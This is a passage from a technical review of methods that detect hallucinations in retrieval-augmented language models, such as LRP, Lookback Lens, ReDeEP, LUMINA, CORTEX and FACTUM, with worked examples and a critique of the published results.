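| Token probabilities | 0.59–0.72 |
| Attention | 0.61–0.81 |
| Activations in the last layer | 0.64–0.80 |

The attribution classifier scored below 0.5 in 15 of the 24 tests. On the three single-topic sets, attributions were on average more concentrated for false answers than for true ones, the reverse of the expected pattern.

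The test may have underestimated attribution. Snyder and colleagues computed attributions only for the first token of each answer, and 96% of the answers began with a line break. How much "Germany" contributed to a line break is weak evidence of whether the model knows "Berlin". Attention and activations at that position were still useful for detecting hallucinations, probably because they already contain information about the coming answer. However, early trials that combined all the answer's tokens brought no meaningful improvement, so there is little reason to expect much from attribution in this setting.

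### Layer-wise relevance propagation

With a document in the prompt, an attribution has somewhere more informative to point. LRP4RAG uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network:

1. When the model generates a token, LRP assigns that token a relevance equal to its score before the model converts scores to probabilities.
2. LRP divides this relevance among the numbers in the previous layer, in proportion to what each contributed.
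3. It repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the tokens of the prompt.

Suppose a number $z_j$ in one layer is the sum of contributions $w_{ji}x_i$ from the layer before. If $R_j$ is its relevance, then input $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

If $z_j$ is 4, with 3 coming from one input and 1 from another, and its relevance is 0.8, the inputs receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. This conservation rule keeps the total relevance the same on the way back, apart from small approximations. Attention layers need further rules because they multiply their inputs as well as adding them.

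The result is a table with a row for each answer token and a column for each prompt token. If the chatbot answers "30 days" from the policy page, the row for "30" should have high values in the columns for the page's line about laptops.

### LRP4RAG

Hu and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to 989 RAGTruth responses from each of two generators, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. That number matches RAGTruth's question-answering task, so the responses probably all come from that task, and a detector couldn't improve its score by recognising which task a response belonged to. Sound answers had a higher median relevance to the prompt than hallucinated ones, and the difference was clearer for Llama-2-7B.

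They first tried a threshold on the average relevance, then trained standard classifiers on the relevance values. In a third version, LRP selects the 20% of document sentences with the highest relevance, and a language model separately picks the sentences it rates most important. The model then checks whether the two selections agree with each other and with the answer. The first row of the table shows the accuracy of giving every answer the more common label.

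| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for every answer | 51.6% | 59.7% |
| Threshold on relevance | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| Best classifier on relevance | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Version with a language model | 73.4% | 71.7% |

The amount of relevance alone is therefore a weak signal for the 7B model, and for the 13B model it was no better than labeling every answer sound. The classifiers did better, but the best one for each generator did poorly on the other. A support vector machine scored 69.2% on the 7B model but 63.6% on the 13B model, while the network that scored 69.9% on the 13B model scored 58.8% on the 7B model. The most accurate version also includes ordinary consistency checks against the document, so its 73.4% can't be credited to attribution alone.

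The comparison with earlier detectors is unreliable. Perplexity and two other uncertainty scores have identical results for both generators, to the hundredth of a percentage point. The generators wrote different answers with different numbers of hallucinations, so at least one set of figures is almost certainly wrong. The F1 scores are also not all comparable. The reported precision, recall and accuracy are consistent only if the version with a language model uses sound answers as the positive class, while the classifiers and the prompted baselines use hallucinated answers. On the 13B model, that version's F1 of 0.76 would be about 0.66 with hallucinated answers as the positive class.

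### Attribution between sentences

Averaging attribution scores over all the tokens in an answer dilutes the useful part, because most words are not claims. In "You can return a laptop within 30 days", the model relies on the retrieved page for "30" but hardly for "can" or "a". *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called SIRG, which splits the documents and the answer into sentences and computes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) only for content words, such as nouns, verbs, names and negations. It then links each answer sentence to the earlier sentences that contributed most to it, whether from the documents or the answer itself. A fine-tuned version of the document checker AlignScore judges each answer sentence together with its linked sentences. SIRG flags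 the whole answer if the share of suspicious sentences exceeds a threshold.

The paper reports an F1 for sound answers of 0.77 on Llama-2-7B and 0.82 on Llama-2-13B for SIRG, compared with 0.74 and 0.76 for LRP4RAG. On 13B, SIRG with a looser threshold passed every sound answer with a precision of 72.9%, which gives an F1 of 0.84. These figures fit a test set of 199 answers, 145 of them sound. If that is right, the looser setting flagged nothing, and the main 13B result is lower than the score for flagging nothing. The two methods' scores are also not comparable, because LRP4RAG's figures, which the paper copied from the original study, come from a set with a smaller share of sound answers, where flagging nothing gives an F1 of only 0.75.

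SIRG's more useful result is a check on the attributions. On 100 examples, adding or removing sentences in order of relevance changed the probability of the model's text much more than adding or removing them in random order, so LRP seems to find the sentences the model used.

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes between kinds of word. It divides each token's probability among seven sources, including the question, the documents, the answer so far and the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with memory. It then averages the shares for each part of speech, because a large share from memory is normal for "the" or "of" but suspicious for a name. For one Llama-2-7B response, a small contribution from the documents to nouns pushed the detector's prediction towards hallucination.

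### Lookback Lens

LRP requires a pass back through the network for every answer token. Attention is cheaper because the model computes it anyway. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use it to compare how much the model attends to the context and to its own answer so far. A model computes attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, of which Llama-2-7B has 1,024. For each head, let $A_{\text{context}}$ be the average attention per context token and $A_{\text{new}}$ the average per token already generated. The lookback ratio is

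$$\text{LR}=\frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}}+A_{\text{new}}}.$$

Suppose the context is a ten-token line from the policy page and the chatbot has written 20 tokens. If a head gives each context token an attention of 0.06 and each new token 0.02, the ratio is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. This ratio uses the average attention per token. The head's total attention is split 0.6 to 0.4, which would suggest a weaker preference for the page.

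The detector is a logistic regression on the ratios of all heads, averaged over a stretch of text. Chuang and colleagues trained it on either answers or news summaries and tested it on the other task. Llama-2-7B wrote both kinds of text from documents, and GPT-4o labeled them. In one test, each stretch was entirely sound or entirely hallucinated, which an operator can't arrange in practice. In the other, they divided the text into windows of eight tokens. The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of a probe on the internal states of one layer.

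| Test | Lookback Lens | Internal-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Marked stretches, questions to summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Marked stretches, summaries to questions | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Windows, questions to summaries | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Windows, summaries to questions | 0.660 | 0.588 |

On windows from the task they were trained on, the probe scored 0.95–0.97 and Lookback Lens 0.85–0.87. The score based on attention ratios therefore fell less when the task changed, but an AUROC of 0.66 is still low. Chuang and colleagues also used Lookback Lens to choose among eight candidate continuations during generation. This raised the share of faithful summaries on another news collection from 49.0% to 58.6%, so the score is useful even where it is far from accurate.

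More attention to the documents does not always indicate sound text. A high ratio pointed to sound text in heads with positive weights, but to hallucination in heads with negative weights. A detector restricted to the 100 most positive heads scored 0.754 when moved from questions to summaries, compared with 0.828 for one using the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads keep the answer consistent with itself, which requires attention to the answer as well as the documents.

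A trained Lookback Lens is also specific to the model it was trained on. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers and heads. For one hallucinated token from RAGTruth's data-to-text task, the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions had a correlation of only 0.04 between the two models. Head 13 in layer 30 had nearly the highest possible ratio in Llama and almost none in Mistral. When Chuang and colleagues transferred their detector from Llama-2-7B to the 13B version by fitting a linear map between the two sets of heads, AUROC on annotated spans fell from 0.84 to between 0.74 and 0.78. LEMON, like *CHORD*'s detector, does not depend on the order of the heads within a layer. Across 16 models and six datasets for hallucinations and jailbreaks, it beat the strongest baseline by up to 14 points of AUROC on models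 it had not been trained on.

### Distances between prompt and answer

Oblovatny and colleagues compare the prompt and the answer directly, on the assumption that a hallucinated answer lies further from its documents. They take the vectors that selected attention heads compute for the prompt's tokens and for the answer's tokens, and measure the distance between the two groups with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k(x,y)$ be a similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. With $x,x'$ standing for prompt vectors and $y,y'$ for answer vectors,

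$$\text{MMD}^2=\text{mean }k(x,x')+\text{mean }k(y,y')-2\,\text{mean }k(x,y).$$

If the average similarity is 0.5 within the prompt, 0.6 within the answer and 0.4 between them, the distance is 0.5 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the similarity between them rises to 0.55, the distance falls to 0. A resampling test then estimates how unusual the distance would be if the prompt and answer came from the same distribution, which makes long and short answers comparable. The final score averages over at most six attention heads, which Oblovatny and colleagues chose using labelled examples.

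For Mistral-7B and two Llama-2 models, the distance had an AUROC of 0.64–0.69 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.53–0.60 on its summaries. Maximum entropy, an uncertainty score that makes no explicit comparison with the documents, did about as well, with 0.62–0.68 and 0.53–0.60. The distance did much better on SQuAD, with an AUROC of 0.78–0.94. The paper reports the same figures for XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries, but its other tables give 0.55–0.60 for XSum, so the higher figures are probably a copying error.

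The heads can also be chosen without hallucination labels, using pairs of sentences in which one either follows from the other or doesn't. Performance depends heavily on which collection of pairs is used. On SQuAD with Llama-2-13B, heads chosen on one collection gave an AUROC of 0.94, and heads chosen on another gave 0.43. An operator without labels couldn't tell which collection to use.

### Removing the documents

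Attention and relevance describe one run of a model, whereas removing the documents tests what would have happened without them. Bouke's gap is the average change in a sentence's log probability when the documents are removed from a scoring model's input. It is simple to use because it needs neither training nor access to the generator. It also works better on sentences than on whole answers. Ranking responses by their lowest sentence gap gave an AUROC of 0.814 on RAGTruth, while averaging over all sentences gave 0.736, presumably because the sound sentences offset the bad one in the average.

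Bouke compared the gap with detectors that judge the text directly. The table gives the AUROC for finding unsupported sentences. TofuEval contains summaries of meetings. The judge is a prompted 14-billion-parameter model, the same size as the scoring model.

| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
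| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language-model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

With a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, calculating the gap took about 1/47 as much computation as the judge, and the gap still reached 0.717 on RAGTruth. But MiniCheck was far more accurate and took only 1.7 times as much computation as calculating the gap with this small model. Adding the gap and related features to MiniCheck or the judge didn't improve either.

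The method can also remove one passage of the documents at a time and return the one whose removal most lowers a sentence's probability. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and found that the returned passage fully supported 58% of them and at least partly supported 82.5%. Unlike a single score, the passage gives a person reviewing the chatbot's answers a place to start reading.

### From use to support

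Detecting hallucinations this way requires that the score measure how much the model used the documents, and that little use mean the answer is unsupported. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good. It includes SIRG's removal test and an experiment by Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*. They took a part of Qwen3-8B's internal states that has little direct effect on the choice of the next word, and shuffled it between token positions in four layers. On one set of questions whose passage contradicted a known fact, the rate at which the model preferred the passage's answer fell from 88% to 22%. On yes-or-no questions without a passage, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Shuffling another part of the states, chosen to do equal damage to general text prediction, left the preference for the passage at 81%. The first shuffle had a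 much smaller effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference fell from 83% to 65%.

Even a perfect measure of use would not settle the second condition, because a model can rely heavily on a passage and misread it. For example, a policy might read "laptops 30 days, opened software 14 days", and the model might answer that laptops have 14 days. The "14" came from the page, so its relevance and its lookback ratio could both be high. The answer is about the same subject as the page, so the distance between them is small. If the page raises the probability of "14" from 0.1 to 0.5, that token's log probability rises by ln 5, or 1.6. In a sentence of eight tokens, this adds 1.6/8 = 0.2 to the gap, which makes the sentence look better supported. Hu and colleagues report a real case, in which a model was asked about the oldest schools in California. LRP showed that the model had drawn on the passage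 with the right schools, yet its answer was wrong.

Such misreadings may account for only a minority of contradictions. Bouke tested a classifier that combined the gap with related features, perplexity and length. It detected contradictions about as well as invented additions, with AUROCs of 0.777 and 0.770 respectively. The score for contradictions would probably be lower if most of them came from close but mistaken reading.

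The opposite case is a supported answer that the model took from memory. If the chatbot already knows the 30-day rule, it may hardly use the page, and a detector that measures use of the page would flag a correct and supported answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether a cited document supports a statement from whether the model relied on it. They call a citation added to fit an existing belief post-rationalization. In their experiment, the model did not rely on the cited document for up to 57% of citations. Supported answers from memory probably also explain the gap's poor result on RAGBench. They could also explain why Soudani's correction stopped helping when a comparison of token probabilities replaced the document checker.

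Like a document checker, a measure of document use will pass a false answer copied from a bad document. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models answered 2,350 questions with a misleading passage in the prompt. They repeated the planted false answer 59.6% of the time and gave the right answer from memory 4.3% of the time.

A detector can reduce the first problem by using attribution to find the relevant passage and then checking what the passage says, as SIRG and the best version of LRP4RAG do. A document checker that reads the whole text can also do this without attribution. MiniCheck outperforms the gap, which suggests that an operator should usually start with a document checker and add attribution to show reviewers which passage to read.

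### The same signals without documents

Software can still compute most of these signals in plain generation, but they no longer measure what their designers intended.

| Signal | In plain generation |
|---|---|
| Relevance (LRP) | Divides the answer among the question's tokens and earlier answer tokens |
| Lookback ratio | Compares attention to the question with attention to the answer so far |
| Distance between prompt and answer | Measures how far the answer lies from the question |
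| Gap | Is always zero |

With no documents to remove, the two prompts are identical, so the gap is zero for every sentence and the AUROC is 0.5. The distance could even be misleading, because a good answer to a short question has to add something the question doesn't contain. An answer such as "30 days" adds new information whether it is right or wrong.

Attention still has some value for detecting hallucinations when prompts contain no documents, since Snyder and colleagues' classifier reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.81 on such prompts. Without documents to attend to, the classifier must have used a different pattern from the one Lookback Lens was designed to detect. An operator who wants an attention-based detector for generation both with and without retrieval would therefore probably have to train it separately for each.

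## Detectors that separate documents from memory

A low score for document use may indicate that the chatbot ignored the policy page when it wrote "14 days", but it doesn't show what the chatbot used instead. ReDeEP and several later detectors also estimate how much the model relied on memory. They are based on the hypothesis that a model makes unsupported claims when it relies too much on memory and too little on the documents.

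### Copying heads and feed-forward layers

Each layer of a language model changes a token's vector in two steps. First, the attention heads add information from earlier tokens, including those of the retrieved documents. Then a feed-forward layer adds another vector, which it computes from the token's current vector and its own weights. Researchers commonly treat feed-forward layers as the place where a model stores facts. But the output of these layers depends on the retrieved documents as well as on memory, because their input already contains the information that attention added.

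Some attention heads mostly copy the tokens they attend to. When such a head attends to "30" in the policy page, it makes the model more likely to write "30". Sun and colleagues identify these heads from the model's weights by estimating whether attending to a token generally raises that token's probability.

ReDeEP's external-context score measures, for one head and one answer token, whether the answer resembles the part of the documents that the head attended to:

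1. Take the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention from the head.
2. Average their vectors from the model's final layer. Call the result $e$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between $e$ and the answer token's own final-layer vector $x$.

$$\mathcal{E}=\frac{e\cdot x}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

The parametric-knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. It uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's last step, turning a vector into word probabilities, to a vector from an earlier layer. ReDeEP does this just before and just after the feed-forward layer, which gives two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$. It then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

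$$\mathcal{P}=\frac12\sum_v p_v\ln\frac{p_v}{m_v}+\frac12\sum_v q_v\ln\frac{q_v}{m_v},\qquad m_v=\frac{p_v+q_v}{2}$$

The sums run over all words $v$ in the vocabulary, and the score is zero if the layer changes nothing. The hallucination score of a token combines the two measures over selected layers $l$ and heads $h$:

$$H=\alpha\sum_{l}\mathcal{P}^{\,l}-\beta\sum_{l,h}\mathcal{E}^{\,l,h}$$

The score of a response is the average over its tokens.

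### One token worked through

Suppose the policy page has 20 tokens, so the top 10% is two tokens. Their final-layer vectors are (2, 4) and (4, 4), which average (3, 4). The chatbot has written the token "14", whose vector is (1, 0). The external-context score is 3/5 = 0.6.

Before the feed-forward layer, the logit lens gives "30" a probability of 0.8 and "14" a probability of 0.2. After the layer, these probabilities are swapped, and the divergence between the two distributions is 0.19. With one head, one layer, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the hallucination score is 0.19 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.07.

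If the chatbot had written "30" instead, its vector might be (4, 3), which gives an external-context score of 24/25 = 0.96. If the feed-forward layer raised "30" only from 0.8 to 0.9, the divergence would be 0.01. The hallucination score would then be 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.96 = −0.18, so "14" is the more suspicious answer, as intended.

However, the divergence does not depend on the direction of the change. A feed-forward layer that raised the probability of "30" from 0.2 to 0.8 would also score 0.19, even though it moved the model towards the page's answer. The parametric-knowledge score therefore measures how much the layer changed the model's prediction, and only indirectly whether memory overrode the documents.

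ReDeEP also has a faster version that works on chunks of text. For each chunk of the response, it finds the document chunk that receives the most attention and uses a separate embedding model to measure how similar the two chunks are. Its external-context score is therefore partly a text comparison, much like the one a document checker makes.

### Evidence for the mechanism

Sun and colleagues computed both scores for Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth's training responses. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the external-context score was higher on average for sound responses than for hallucinated ones. The difference tended to be larger in copying heads, with a correlation of 0.41. Late feed-forward layers had higher parametric-knowledge scores for hallucinated responses.

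To test for a causal link, they disturbed the model and measured how much the probability of sound responses fell. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise in one test and multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten in the other. Both changes lowered the probability significantly more than the same change to nearby heads or layers. This shows that these parts matter for writing sound text, but not that disturbing them makes the model write false claims from memory, since the changes could just as well produce nonsense.

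A related experiment comes closer to testing the hypothesis. Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late feed-forward layers when a token's hallucination score was above a threshold. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than the unmodified model's, as the hypothesis predicts. But the experiment changed both parts at once, so it can't show whether reducing memory's influence helped.

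Another result complicates the hypothesis. For hallucinated responses from Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues identified the document passage the model attended to most while writing the unsupported words. GPT-4o judged that this was the passage needed to expose the error in 77.5% of cases. The model had usually attended to the right passage, and they conclude that it lost the information in later steps, but the result would be the same if the model had misread the passage.

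### ReDeEP's published results

The table gives AUROCs from Sun and colleagues. The best earlier detector differs from row to row.

| Generator and test set | Best earlier detector | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.746 |
| Llama-2-13B, RAGTruth | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Llama-3-8B, RAGTruth | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.795 |
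| Llama-2-13B, Dolly | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.735 |

The chunk version of ReDeEP clearly leads on Dolly for the two Llama-2 models. However, the RAGTruth scores pool three tasks, and a rule that flags every data-to-text response scores nearly as well as ReDeEP on the pooled data. Within single tasks, Dubanowska and colleagues measured AUROCs for ReDeEP of only 0.53 to 0.67 on Llama-2-13B and 0.51 to 0.60 on Llama-3-8B.

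Some of the baseline results are also doubtful. Perplexity, length-normalised entropy (predictive entropy adjusted for answer length) and two other methods have results that are identical to the fourth decimal place for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. At least one set must be wrong, since the two models wrote different responses. For length-normalised entropy on RAGTruth, Sun and colleagues report 0.591 for both models, but Yeh and colleagues later measured 0.696 and 0.768.

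ReDeEP needs labelled data to choose its heads, layers and weights, and the best choices vary widely. The chunk version for Llama-2-7B uses three heads, four layers and $\beta=0.6$ on RAGTruth, but seven heads, three layers and $\beta=1.6$ on Dolly. The token version for Llama-3-8B uses 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward layers, which hardly fits the idea that hallucinations come from a few late layers. Dubanowska and colleagues found that settings tuned on RAGTruth did no better than guessing on Dolly.

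### Semantic entropy in both scores

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps ReDeEP's structure but changes what both scores measure. Wang worries that two answers with the same meaning, such as "30 days" and "within a month of purchase, that is 30 days", can produce quite different internal states and so different hallucination scores. Wang therefore trains linear probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single internal state, without drawing samples. The memory score becomes the change in estimated entropy across a feed-forward layer. The document score compares the answer token's estimated entropy with that of the document tokens it attends to.

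As written, the formula lowers the hallucination score when the answer token has higher entropy than the document tokens. This reverses the usual interpretation, in which high semantic entropy suggests hallucination.

The gains over ReDeEP are small. Across three generators and two test sets, the AUROC changed by between −0.001 and +0.025. Wang reports accuracy improvements of 3% to 10%, but the detailed results show gains of at most 2.8 percentage points, and a loss of 1.2 points for Llama 3 on HalluRAG. These results give little evidence that ReDeEP's main problem was measuring wording instead of meaning, though measuring meaning may still be sensible.

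### LUMINA and the cost of tuning

Yeh and colleagues presented LUMINA at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It has the same two-part structure, but its scores don't require choosing attention heads or layers, and it weights documents and memory equally by default.

To measure how much the model uses the documents, LUMINA runs it on the finished answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and compares the next-word probabilities using the maximum mean discrepancy. With LUMINA's similarity measure, this equals half the squared distance between the average word vectors under the two sets of probabilities, with every word vector first scaled to length 1.

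For example, the policy page might give "30" a probability of 0.9 and "14" a probability of 0.1, while a random page gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If the vectors for "30" and "14" were at right angles, the score would be 0.36. If their cosine similarity were 0.9, as it might be for two numbers, the score would be 0.036. LUMINA could therefore give little weight to the difference between a right figure and a wrong one.

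For memory, LUMINA measures how late in the network the model settles on its word. Let $f_l$ be the probability that the logit lens gives the model's eventual first choice at layer $l$, $f$ its final probability, and $H_l$ the entropy of the probabilities at that layer. The score is

$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{\sum_l l\,\bigl(1-\min(f_l/f,\,1)\bigr)}{\sum_l l/H_l},$$

with sums over every layer except the last. Take a model with four layers, an entropy of 1 at each, and a final probability of 0.8. If the first three layers give the word 0, 0.2 and 0.8, the score is (1 + 1.5 + 0)/6 = 0.42. If they give 0, 0 and 0.2, the model settles later and the score is (1 + 2 + 2.25)/6 = 0.88. Yeh and colleagues interpret late settling as heavy use of memory.

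LUMINA corrects for sampling by multiplying the memory score by the probability of the word actually written, divided by that of the most likely word. As a side effect, an unlikely wrong word can get a lower hallucination score than the right one would have. Suppose the right figure is "30", with probability 0.9, but the chatbot writes "14", with probability 0.1. The memory score is then multiplied by 0.11 instead of 1, while the document score is the same for either word.

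Yeh and colleagues also tested whether their scores measure what they should. They derived four predictions, all of which held for four generators. One was that answers written without documents should have higher memory scores. With more than 65,000 tokens, though, even tiny differences pass such a test. Two other predictions were that the document score should be higher for summaries than for answers to questions, and that the memory score should be higher for data-to-text writing than for summaries. If the scores differ by task, and data-to-text responses contain the most hallucinations, LUMINA can score higher on pooled RAGTruth data just by telling the tasks apart.

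The table gives AUROCs from Yeh and colleagues' runs. On HalluRAG they used only the prompts whose documents contain the answer.

| Generator and test set | Length-normalised entropy | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | 0.696 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Llama-2-13B, RAGTruth | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| Llama-3-8B, RAGTruth | 0.707 | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| Mistral-7B, RAGTruth | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.769 |
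| Llama-2-7B, HalluRAG | 0.910 | 0.677 | 0.915 |
| Llama-2-13B, HalluRAG | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.917 |
| Mistral-7B, HalluRAG | 0.919 | 0.787 | 0.990 |

LUMINA is the best of the three detectors in every row but one, without task-specific tuning. But an ordinary uncertainty score, which doesn't try to separate documents from memory, comes close in several rows and beats ReDeEP throughout HalluRAG. The HalluRAG figures are also imprecise. The reported precision and recall are consistent with test sets of 79 answers per generator, of which 20, 12 and 10 are hallucinated, so Mistral's 0.990 depends on ten hallucinated answers. HalluRAG counts "I don't know" as a hallucination on these prompts, so some of the hallucinated answers may be refusals.

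LUMINA works fairly well with imperfect documents. Yeh and colleagues removed up to 30% of the sentences from the retrieved text and mixed some of them into the random text. Results on RAGTruth were stable for three generators, but AUPRC fell by more than 0.1 for Llama-2-13B.

### Scores from a 0.6-billion-parameter model

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computes ReDeEP's two scores with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and uses them to check GPT-4.1-mini's answers about the financial reports of large American companies.

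Tan and colleagues computed the external-context score for all 448 heads, rather than a selected few, and the parametric-knowledge score for all 28 layers. After removing redundant features, they trained a classifier on 1,852 of the small model's own answers. LettuceDetect, a document checker, labeled the answers, and the researchers kept an answer if at least one of two language-model judges agreed with its label.

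| Detector, on GPT-4.1-mini's answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a prompt | 0.917 | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| RAGAS | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.762 |
| InterpDetect | 0.629 | 0.940 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with a prompt | 0.788 | 0.313 | 0.448 |

These figures are consistent with InterpDetect catching 78 of the 83 hallucinated answers in the test set and wrongly flagging 46 sound ones. It did far better than the same small model did when asked directly. Computing the scores took 42 seconds per answer on a modest graphics card, whereas LUMINA needs less than a second per response on a much faster one. The labels also give an advantage to detectors that agree with LettuceDetect.

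Tan and colleagues again found more feed-forward activity in late layers for hallucinated answers, but in Qwen3-0.6B they found no link between copying heads and hallucination. The scores measure the observer model's memory, not that of GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote the answers, so they could predict errors without measuring why GPT-4.1-mini made them. They may instead reflect how the observer reacts when an answer doesn't match its source. This explanation may also apply to LUMINA's scores, since LUMINA also works with other models as observers.

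### Comparing each token with and without documents

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate memory score. An observer model processes the question and finished answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without. For each answer token, CORTEX subtracts the final-layer vector without the documents from the one with them to get the difference $\Delta h_i$. If a token is not hallucinated, its vector should change in a recognisable way when the documents are present.

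Some sound tokens depend on the page only through earlier words. After "30", the word "days" may follow easily whether or not the page is there. CORTEX therefore computes a second vector, which removes the change explained by preceding tokens:

$$c_i=\Delta h_i-\sum_{j<i}a_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to the earlier answer token $j$. If "30" changed by (2, 0), "days" changed by (1.6, 0.1), and the attention from "days" to "30" is 0.7, the remainder for "days" is (0.2, 0.1). A small neural network then predicts from both vectors whether each token is hallucinated. Finally, a smoothing step makes neighbouring tokens more likely to get the same label, because human annotators mark whole phrases.

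Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, so differences between tasks cannot raise its score. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the observer. RAGLens is a classifier that uses features a separate network extracts from internal states.

| Detector | AUPRC, tokens | AUROC, tokens | AUROC, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.418 | 0.882 | 0.860 |
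| RAGLens | 0.458 | 0.908 | 0.881 |
| CORTEX, difference only | 0.473 | 0.907 | 0.885 |
| CORTEX, both vectors | 0.534 | 0.916 | 0.901 |
| CORTEX, with smoothing | 0.594 | 0.937 | 0.908 |

CORTEX is clearly the best of these detectors at locating the wrong words. Comparing vectors with and without documents accounts for little of the gain, because on its own it hardly improves on RAGLens, which uses a single set of states. The smoothing step would work with any token-level detector. CORTEX's advantage is smaller for whole answers, and on HalluRAG it was about equal to SAPLMA, with both scoring AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.87.

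### How much the memory score adds

If unsupported answers come from an imbalance, a detector should need both sides of it. Sun and colleagues tested each score separately. These are the AUROCs of the token version on RAGTruth:

| Generator | Memory score only | Document score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

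Adding the memory score to the document score raises AUROC by less than 0.02. The results on Dolly are less clear. The chunk version gained 0.10 from the memory score with Llama-2-13B, and with Llama-3-8B the memory score alone did nearly as well as both scores together. Yeh and colleagues found that combining LUMINA's two scores worked better than either alone for all four generators. The memory score therefore seems to help, but not consistently, and low use of the documents is often the more useful signal.

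Sun and colleagues also looked at non-hallucinated answers to questions that the model could answer without documents. These had higher document scores and lower memory scores than hallucinated answers. This pattern is easier to explain if memory and documents can support the same answer, because the feed-forward layers then have less to change. If the two simply competed, knowing the answer should make the model rely more on memory.

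Lu and colleagues object that documents and memory are not the only two sources. Their method, TPA, treats a large contribution from the final normalisation step to numbers in the output as one sign of hallucination. This step mostly rescales the vector before the model predicts a word, so its contribution comes from neither the retrieved documents nor an obvious store of facts. A detector can learn from this signal, but the imbalance hypothesis does not explain it.

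### False citations

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower error, in which the model cites a document that doesn't support the claim. Suppose the chatbot writes "Laptops can be returned within 30 days [Source: 2]", but source 2 is the page about phones. The claim is true and another retrieved page supports it, so only the citation is wrong.

Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each cited document supported the sentence that cited it. It found 93 false citations among the 3-billion model's 301 and 107 among the 8-billion model's 572. On a sample, its judgments agreed substantially with those of human assessors.

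For each citation number, Dassen and colleagues computed four scores:

- Context alignment is similar to ReDeEP's external-context score, but weights all document tokens by attention.
- Attention to the first token of the prompt matters because models often use that token while combining information from long texts.
- Parametric force is the length of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds.
- Pathway alignment is the cosine similarity between what attention adds and what the feed-forward layer adds.

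In both models, correct citations had more parametric force than false ones, the opposite of what a simple imbalance would predict. Dassen and colleagues suggest that memory corroborates the documents when a citation is right. Correct citations also had higher pathway alignment in the smaller model. In the larger one, the direction of this difference depended on the classifier, and context alignment was just as unstable.

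Detection results point the same way. The table gives the range of AUROC across three types of classifier. Perplexity needs no classifier.

| Scores | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP's two scores | 0.588–0.668 | 0.536–0.613 |
| Perplexity | 0.638 | 0.670 |
| FACTUM's four scores | 0.682–0.715 | 0.693–0.737 |

These findings count against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which more feed-forward activity means more error, but they don't refute it for ordinary claims. A model can't have stored which of 15 documents supports a sentence, so a wrong citation number is unlikely to come from a remembered fact that the model used instead of the documents. The length of an added vector also differs from ReDeEP's divergence, because a long vector may leave the prediction unchanged. Dassen and colleagues summarized each score across layers with one number,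 such as an average or a slope, which they chose for its predictive value. The direction of the effect holds for those summaries but may not hold for feed-forward activity in general.

### When memory is right or copying goes wrong

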